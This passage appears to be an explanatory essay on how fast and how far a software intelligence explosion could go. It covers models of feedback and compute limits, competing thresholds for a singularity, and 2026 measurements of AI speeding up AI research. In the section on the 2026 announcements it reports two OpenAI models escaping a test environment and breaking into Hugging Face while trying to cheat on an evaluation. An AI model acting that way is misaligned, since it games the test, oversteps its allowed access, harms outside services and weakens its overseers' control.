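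*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the ceiling on total efficiency gains at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It treats this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, because the effective computing power behind AI, counting both chips and algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. The largest efficiency gain it cites from the historical record is a hundredfold, for GPT-2 over three years. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that the range should be much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. Gains this large also have no historical precedent, which is a reason to consider lower ceilings.

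### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over research at a company where software has been doubling every three months, the figure Davidson and Houlden use. They count any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI as a doubling. Their median speed-up of 8 shortens the next doubling to about 11 days. Suppose also that r = 2, which is above their median but well within their range.

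In the model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here p measures how much research speeds up when more labour is added in parallel, and the median estimate for it is 0.3. With that value and r = 2, each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the last. The second takes 10.3 days, the third 9.3 and the fourth 8.4. If r never changed, software would become infinitely good on day 116.

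The example can also include a ceiling at six years of overall AI progress, the bottom of their range. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The ceiling is therefore 48 doublings away. They assume that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. In this example, r falls to 1 after 24 doublings.

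| Doublings completed | Equivalent progress at the old rate | Day reached without a ceiling | Day reached with a ceiling | Next doubling with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 65 | 66 | 5.3 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 94 | 99 | 3.0 days |
| 24 | 3 years | 106 | 120 | 2.3 days |
| 32 | 4 years | 111 | 140 | 3.2 days |
| 40 | 5 years | 114 | 188 | 17 days |

For the first three months, the two curves are almost identical. The curve with a ceiling rises fastest around day 120, when software doubles every two or three days, and then slows sharply. By about day 349, software has doubled 44 times, and the next doubling would take nearly six months. The company gets about five and a half years of progress in one year and very little in the next, unless it buys more chips or finds a new approach.

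With the median value for every parameter, the ceiling is 11 years away and r starts at 1.2, so it drops below 1 after about 15 doublings. The pace of software progress rises from 8 times the old rate to only about 11 times before it declines. The first year brings a little over four years of overall progress. Holding the initial speed-up steady would have brought four, so most of this progress comes from automating the research, and the feedback loop adds little.

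### Davidson and Houlden's probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. The table shows their results. For comparison, it also shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would produce if the pace stayed constant, with no feedback and no ceiling.

| Overall progress at the recent rate | Their model | Constant speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
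| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are nearly the same in both columns, so their main claim, that a software intelligence explosion will probably fit more than three years of progress into one, depends heavily on their guess about the initial jump. Someone who expected a jump of only two to six times should consider three years of progress in one year much less likely. Feedback matters more over four months because it can concentrate progress into a short burst.

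Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three took it from ChatGPT to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. Six years of progress would mean a millionfold increase in effective computing power. Using estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. They don't think 30 years of progress could happen in one year without a major change of paradigm.

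Their results are less extreme than some well-known scenarios. They give about a 20 per cent chance that the explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. They also say readers should not put much faith in the specific numbers, which is fair because many of the inputs are guesses.

### Training runs and human checks

New models take time to train, up to several months for the largest, and this is the generation time that Ord considers so important. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools, need no retraining.

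When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, the probabilities hardly changed. This result is limited by their assumption that training could keep getting shorter as long as progress kept speeding up. If a useful training run always took at least a month, a year's gains would have to come from at most twelve big steps or from improvements between training runs. The doubling times of two or three days in the example above would then be averages at best.

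Davidson and Houlden also assume in their model that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risks. A company that spent two weeks reviewing each doubling could complete no more than 26 in a year, equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress. People could therefore deliberately keep an explosion small. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies agree in advance not to let software progress exceed some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, unless specific protections are in place.

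### Whether researchers can replace computing power

AI research is largely experimental, and experiments need chips. A sceptic can therefore doubt that progress would keep accelerating even if AI supplied unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers, because most of them would be waiting for the results of their experiments.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 with a standard formula from economics. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, applies the formula to AI research:

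pace of progress = [½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's levels. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows, and the pace approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 0, the pace has no maximum.

| ρ | Maximum speed-up with today's chips |
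|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |
| 0 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett noted that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research. As an example, they used a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. They concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, who has been told that economists' estimates for ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, couldn't see exactly how they reached that figure. But a maximum speed-up of six would rule out most of the scenarios in his papers, which assume ρ = 0.

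Davidson gives several reasons for thinking manufacturing is a poor guide. In studies like this one, the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply research labour by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to zero. Jones suggested that this is because firms eventually find new ways to use plentiful labour. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

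Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can keep growing even if the supply of chips is fixed. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer of those experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't strictly limit progress. It doesn't show that progress would have continued without larger training runs, because training runs grew throughout the period.

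Davidson's last main argument is that the maximum speeds in the table are implausibly low. He thinks that if companies had trillions of superintelligent researchers today, they could surely improve algorithms more than ten times as fast, by designing better experiments, stopping failed ones early and relying more on small tests. That is plausible, but nobody has seen such researchers at work, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

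He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing power would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective computing power for training would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economics paper, used data from leading AI companies to measure the trade-off between labour and computing power directly, and reached two different results. In the estimate based on total research computing power, labour appeared able to replace computing power. In the estimate based on how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the two inputs appeared to be complements, meaning that neither could make up for a lack of the other. The result therefore depends on the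 same disagreement about near-frontier experiments.

### New evidence in 2026

Many estimates of r assumed that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, offers a new guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay says that this change should raise estimates of r several-fold, but by the usual definition it should roughly double them, because tenfold is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6.

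The other revision lowers r. Some algorithms save more computing power in larger training runs. One set of experiments compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold for modern methods over the LSTM, mostly from two innovations. Much of the progress that looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would mostly disappear.

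Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this when they cut r from 3 to 1.7, but they based the cut on a comparison of two estimates for image recognition. The right correction for language models could be much larger, or it could be smaller if better data explains most of the recent progress, since gains from data may depend less on scale. The essay's author leans towards thinking the bottlenecks are strong and now considers a software explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives 10 to 40 per cent for nearly the same outcome, so the two sides disagree less about the odds than their arguments suggest.

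To decide between them, researchers would have to measure how much software progress slows when a team has fewer chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning computing budgets at random. Adding researchers would be much less informative. In Davidson's formula, a company with ten times as many researchers would work 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 2.4 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, and random variation could easily hide that difference. Cutting a team's chips by 99% would slow it tenfold at ρ = 0 and about 26-fold at ρ = −0.4. Even then, the results would apply more to present human researchers than to AI systems that could redesign the whole research process.

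A second test would train models with old and new algorithms at much larger scales, to see how far the gains depend on size. The transformer comparison stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so its 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude. According to the Epoch essay, the researchers probably kept their experiments small because they were short of computing power.

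## Thresholds: how authors say when it has begun

Experiments with computing budgets could show whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. By the summer of 2026, the heads of several AI companies were already saying that the singularity had arrived or was close. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as the start. Authors have proposed judging this by what AI systems can do, how much human help they need, how fast AI improves, how fast the world economy grows, and how far ahead anyone can predict.

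A threshold is most useful if people can tell at the time that they have crossed it, and less useful if they could cross it without anything dramatic following. A petite singularity would be enough to cross some of these thresholds, but others require the full one.

### What AI systems can do

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its thresholds by the people an AI system could replace. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an automated coder can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, so the company could replace its entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher can do the rest of the research as well, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. To get from the first to the second, an AI system must match the best human researcher at research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from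 them.

The group defines its higher thresholds by comparing AI's lead over the best humans with the gaps between humans. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of its median researcher. Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

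How far ahead that is depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median researcher gets 1 unit of progress out of each experiment and the best researcher gets 4. Measured as a difference, the gap is 3 units, so an AI system with twice that lead over the best researcher gets 4 + 6 = 10 units. Measured as a ratio, the gap is a factor of 4. Twice that on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 16, so the system gets 4 × 16 = 64 units.

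The automated coder threshold is easier to check, at least for a company, which could give all its coding to AI for a few months and see whether the work suffered. Outsiders have to estimate, as the AI Futures Project does by extending the trend in METR's time horizon and guessing how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

Either of the first two thresholds could be crossed without an explosion. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until the company gets more computing power. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the automated coder, leaving a 40 per cent chance that it would take longer or never arrive.

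The software industry has already had a mild version of this experience. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2026 that AI was writing basically all the code at many companies and teams. They still needed people, they shipped software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. Writing all the code is a weaker condition than replacing all the coders, who also decide what to build and deal with what breaks. His example therefore shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of whether AI can replace coders, but it doesn't show that a true automated coder would change little.

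OpenAI also has a capability threshold, which it hopes to reach by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as working towards an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". (Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend.) The phrase doesn't specify how much progress the AI must make or how much human help it can have.

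OpenAI's threshold, read loosely, describes systems that already exist. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives the example of AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model. OpenAI presumably means something much more capable, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's judgement that it had succeeded.

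### How much human help they need

A stricter threshold is the first AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement, which is how The Indian Express defines recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* uses a looser definition, in which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Both are narrower than the common definition, which covers any loop in which AI helps build better AI.

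A company could meet one definition without meeting the other. If an AI system designs and trains one successor entirely alone, but the successor can't do the same, the company meets only the first definition because the process doesn't repeat. If AI systems produce five generations in a row and a person approves each training run, the company fails the first definition but probably meets the second, even though this would change the world far more than the single successor.

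A company would know whether its staff had intervened, so the threshold is measurable if "involvement" is clearly defined. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. If choosing the goal counts as involvement, even Good's docile ultraintelligent machine might never meet the strict definition, because it would take instructions.

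AI could also cross the threshold without improving quickly. A system might take a year to build a successor only 1 per cent better than itself. Research could also speed up a great deal while people were still involved, so anyone who waited for full automation could miss most of the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

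Klainerman doubts that progress on separate parts adds up to a loop that runs by itself. He compares the problem to making a living cell from non-living chemicals. Chemists have had much success with individual components, but reactions that work alone can fail when other compounds are present. He thinks an AI system that sustained its own improvement, using only computing resources, power and data, would be a radically different achievement from one that improves particular components under human direction.

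The comparison is a fair warning against counting components, but the two tasks differ. The chemists have to assemble a working system from parts that have never worked together. AI companies already have a working loop that includes people, and they can hand over one step at a time to AI while the loop keeps running. This is more like replacing the parts of a living cell one by one than like creating life. The handover could still fail at the last few steps, which may be the hardest.

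Narayanan expects people to keep exactly those steps. Anthropic grades the tasks in its own research by how much of each one AI does, and no task had reached the highest grade, level 5, when he wrote. He reads level 5 as full autonomy on a task, which is still short of building a successor. He predicts that AI will take over anything people can specify as a task, while people do the hard-to-describe work between tasks. Every task could then reach level 5 without AI ever building a successor alone.

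The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment and proposes a softer threshold. He says it has clearly begun when people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and the acceleration should continue through what would previously have been many years of progress. This is close to what most people want to know, but the last condition is a forecast, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

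### How fast progress runs

The most exact threshold for the pace of progress is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Its July 2026 version has two conditions, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

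Together, these conditions describe AI progress that is roughly twice as fast as it would be if AI did none of the research (an "AI-attributable acceleration" of two).

The threshold depends on which earlier rate is doubled. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year for two years and then by 12 points a year for two more, all before AI helped much. Progress would have to reach 24 points a year, twice the later rate, although 20 would double the average. In Cotra's summary, "sustained" describes only the old rate, so a short burst at the new rate might be enough to meet the threshold.

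It is harder to decide how much of a speedup AI caused. If AI tools make research 1.5 times as fast and faster growth in computing power multiplies the result by 1.4, progress runs 2.1 times as fast as before, though neither cause would have doubled it alone. The two conditions don't settle whether that speedup is plausibly attributable to AI, so someone has to make that judgment.

Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in November 2026 that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The measurement is rough even for people with unusual access. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks, and its 95 per cent interval for the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding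 up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

Other outsiders can check even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

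Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. METR's May review found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Progress at twice the old rate brings ten years' worth of improvement in five, which need not be dramatic, and the pace stays constant if AI's contribution then stops growing. The threshold is compatible with any value of r, so crossing it doesn't show that the feedback loop will keep going. This is an advantage for a petite singularity, because the threshold identifies a limited acceleration without assuming it will become unlimited.

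### How fast the economy grows

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff counts as slow if there is a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period has to be complete because output would usually double over any four-year period that included a sudden one-year doubling. The AI Futures Project cites his essay, "Takeoff speeds", as an argument that takeoff will be slow in this sense.

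World output now grows by around 3 per cent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 per cent a year. Suppose growth rises to 10 per cent, then to 15, 22 and 33 per cent in the next three years. Output has then doubled in four years. If growth continues to rise, to 50, 75 and then 110 per cent, the first one-year doubling comes in the seventh year, after the four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead jumps straight from 3 to 110 per cent, the takeoff counts as fast.

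Even the slow version would be an unprecedented economic change, so crossing this threshold would be dramatic. The threshold is less useful for showing when the change began, because people could confirm the four-year doubling only near the end of the four years, and statistical offices publish output figures months late and then revise them.

It would also miss most petite singularities. A company could make six years of AI progress in one while output barely changed, because other companies would still have to redesign their work before they benefited. Axios similarly argues that daily life could change much more slowly than the AI laboratories do.

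Data on AI companies' revenue is available sooner. The AI Futures Project considers extrapolating this revenue until it makes up most of world output, but says it is unclear what level would count as AGI. Revenue can also rise without any improvement in the models, as more customers adopt existing ones.

### When foresight or control fails

Vinge's threshold is the point beyond which people can no longer foresee what will happen. It is hard to apply in the present because nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives. Expert disagreement isn't a reliable sign either, because experts already disagreed widely. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

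A record of surprises would be better evidence. If events that careful forecasters consider 4 per cent likely happen far more than 4 per cent of the time, their foresight is failing. Zvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had given a recent acceleration on benchmarks about a 4 per cent chance. One such surprise is too few to show that forecasting has broken down. The method could work for individual fields, though, and mathematicians would probably already have a long list of surprises.

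Talk of an "event horizon" often confuses two thresholds, a point of no return and a point beyond which nobody can see. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk's claim in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman's claim in June that we were past the event horizon. Klainerman reads the metaphor as a point of no return, whereas Vinge used the black hole mainly as an image of something nobody can see into. Either condition can hold without the other. A rower just above a waterfall may be unable to turn back and still know exactly what comes next, while a trader can't foresee tomorrow's prices even though the exchange can still suspend trading.

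Zvi defines the point of no return for AI as the time when human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. He expects people to lose that ability gradually, so they could pass this point without noticing. The surest way to find out would be to try to change course and fail.

### A formal metric from 2019

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, tried to replace opinions with a calculation. They listed nine abilities that AGI would need, including learning, creativity and the initiative to find interesting problems, and seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 and AlphaZero's mastery of Go from scratch in 2017. They gave each ability a starting probability of 50 per cent, because no theorem or law of nature rules it out, and then updated that probability for each relevant achievement.

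They updated with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

For reasoning, the odds start at 1 to 1. They rise to 3 to 1 after AlphaGo, 9 to 1 after AlphaZero, 36 to 1 after a program that proved an open mathematical conjecture, and 204 to 1 (a probability of 99.5 per cent) after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Two of the nine abilities have no evidence, so their probability stays at 50 per cent.

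The paper's final result is an 83 per cent probability that AGI will be achieved, which is the plain average of the nine probabilities. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14 per cent. Averaging lets near-certainty about reasoning make up for complete ignorance about initiative.

Bayes' rule is sound, but the authors chose the inputs by judgement, so the result is no more objective than those choices. The list contains seven achievements and no failures, and none of the achievements lowered any of the probabilities. Lara and colleagues also say that the figure doesn't imply a date. The metric therefore measures only how confident its authors were in 2019 that AGI would arrive eventually, and it can't be used to tell whether a singularity has begun.

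### How the thresholds compare

| Threshold | Can people check it at the time? | Could it pass without drama? | What it would pick out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Partly, from inside a company | Yes | A smaller singularity |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Partly, from inside a company | Yes, if progress then fizzles | Either kind |
| OpenAI's AI researcher | Mainly by OpenAI's own judgement | Yes | A smaller singularity |
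| Successor built without people | Yes, once "without people" is clear | Yes, if the successor is barely better | Either kind |
| Twofold acceleration due to AI | Roughly, with access to company data | Yes | A smaller singularity |
| World output doubling in four years or one | Only afterwards | No | Only a very large change |
| Loss of foresight | Poorly | Yes, within a single field | Either kind |
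| Point of no return | Poorly | Yes, people might not notice | Mainly the full singularity |
| 2019 metric | It has a score but no threshold | Yes | Neither |

The thresholds for a smaller singularity are the ones people could pass without much happening. This is partly unavoidable, since a claim that AI will bring less change is easier to satisfy. So anyone who announces that a singularity has begun should say which threshold they mean.

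### The announcements of 2026

Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," but he did not name a threshold. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation.

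Altman's claim fails several of the proposed tests. OpenAI's own automated AI researcher was still a goal for 2028, people still directed the research, and the world economy was far from doubling in four years. His claim is strongest under the acceleration threshold, but METR's measurements came more than three months later and concerned Anthropic, a rival company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, on the gradual view in his 2025 essay, each new capability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived. But ordinary technological progress also produces a steady series of new capabilities, so these signs don't distinguish the singularity from ordinary progress.

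Musk had been making the same claim since January, according to Axios. In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face breach. In a fuller version that Axios quotes, he added that AI was already superhuman at many things. That is true but much too weak as a threshold, since pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

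Musk made a stronger claim on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, without naming the model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The proof is strong evidence of exceptional ability in mathematics, but it falls far short of meeting definitions of superintelligence that cover nearly all fields.

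Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". This implies that the approach to the singularity has begun but that the singularity itself is still ahead. He doesn't specify how far ahead, so his description fits both a decade of slow progress and an intelligence explosion next year.

Clark defined the singularity in an October speech to economists and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He said it means that AI drastically raises the pace of science and technology as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He also said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun.

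This threshold requires acceleration across all of science, which is far more demanding than requiring it in AI research alone. Clark's evidence includes proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses and drug candidates that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These examples show that one technology can contribute to many fields, but not whether those fields, taken together, are moving faster. Clark himself says that research productivity has been falling for half a century.

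Clark also reported that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If METR is right that the company's progress has roughly doubled, most of the extra code has not turned into extra progress. Narayanan describes a similar pattern across science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If so, it would be almost impossible to tell at the time whether Clark's threshold had been met.

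### Facts and definitions

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by the singularity. He tried several definitions and found that none had been met. There was no age of abundance, and some employers who had cut staff because of AI were hiring again. Kurzweil had described the singularity to *Time* as people merging with machines through brain implants, which had not happened. Marcus didn't think the future had become impossible to foresee either.

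He found the claim laughable by Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass every human at every intellectual activity. He had earlier made a bet about ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and he counted at most two that current systems could manage. He made that count before the autumn's proofs, so it may need revision, but a few more successes would still not meet Good's definition.

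Marcus also rejected the idea that AI had moved beyond human control, because a person had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place, and people could still switch the systems off. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a similar argument: the models were pursuing a task people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI managed to shut them down.

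Altman could accept all of this, because his gradual singularity begins while people are still in control. The disagreement is therefore about the definition. Marcus's claim that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the breach, however, is a factual one, and OpenAI could test it by running the same evaluation with the safeguards on.

Riemer and Peter's reply to Altman likewise combines facts with a choice of definition. Drawing on Vinge, they say a singularity requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. They explain on their University of Sydney page that developers fix a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so and was unchanged afterwards.

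One can accept that fact and still reject Riemer and Peter's conclusion. Good's argument needs a machine that designs a better machine, and the better one can be a separate model with new weights. A chain of models could therefore produce an intelligence explosion even if none of them changed while in use. Their stronger point is that people start every training run and curate the data, so the strict autonomy threshold remains unmet. Axios agrees that the industry has not yet closed the loop.

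They also argue that machines can't surpass people in general, because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to rank both. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they mean that no comparison is possible, then no future evidence could show that a singularity had occurred, and their answer to Altman would be the same whatever AI could do. Good's definition avoids most of this problem by comparing people and machines one activity at a time, so researchers can check whether the list of things people do better is getting shorter.

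Some disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definitions. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, only people will make the major improvements that need new ideas, because present systems optimise for objectives that people give them, and he doesn't see how that would produce a new conceptual framework. The AI Futures Project treats research taste as a skill that AI can acquire gradually, until it matches and then passes the best human researcher. Clark expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years, while Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify.

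## How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

Much of the evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models in its own research. The company has published figures on how much code Claude writes, how much research it leads and how fast new models improve. Claude does a large share of the work, but the gain in speed is much smaller.

### Anthropic's own figures

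By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its tool for handing programming work to the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

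In September Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, which is a reason for some caution. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that Anthropic's graph shows AI leading or collaborating on more than 90 per cent of research tasks.

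The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated in the card a speed-up in AI progress of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic did not yet see a sustained twofold acceleration, the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

All three figures can be right, because they measure different things. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write more of it for smaller benefits, such as extra tests or experiments they would once have skipped, so eight times as much code brings less than eight times the benefit. The 26 per cent figure is the share of work that Claude led, and a task Claude leads could still take as long as before. Benchmark scores also lag behind changes in research. Claude led almost nothing in February, and a better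 research process raises scores only after somebody has trained a model using the results.

### Why automating most tasks can fall short of doubling the pace

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a research project has 100 tasks and takes 100 days, and AI then writes all the code ten times as fast as people did.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Days without AI | Days with AI writing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
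| Writing code | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Running experiments | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 55 |

AI does 80 per cent of the tasks, but the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code were written instantly, the project would still take 50 days. The programmers could write ten times as much code per hour, so measuring the gain by the amount of code would greatly overstate it.

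At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the computing term for the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described.

The same arithmetic makes later steps more valuable. Before AI wrote the code, reviewing it ten times as fast would have cut the project from 100 days to 91, making it about 10 per cent faster. Afterwards, the same improvement cuts it from 55 days to 46, making it about 20 per cent faster. If AI then also chose the experiments and interpreted the results ten times as fast, the project would take 28 days and run 3.6 times as fast as it originally did. Most of those 28 days would be spent waiting for experiments, whose speed depends on the supply of computing power. A modest speed-up today could therefore be followed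 by a much larger one after a few more steps.

### Self-reports and trials

People who use AI at work report larger gains than the pace of progress would suggest. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers, who said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They also said the tools made them three times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, since people can do more tasks without producing more value. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

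Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. METR's investigators collected informal polls and interviews there in the autumn, and The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. These estimates make more sense if they describe the tasks people now give to Claude, since it would be odd for the company to be improving its models only about twice as fast if everyone had sped up that much across their whole job.

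Self-reports have been wrong before. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when they used AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). In a later study, METR (2026) found that some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both of the later confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks late-2025 tools probably did speed developers up, and that the gain could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the study. Those omissions are part of why the study's results are unreliable, so it is weak evidence that the gains are small.

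### METR's measurement of the pace

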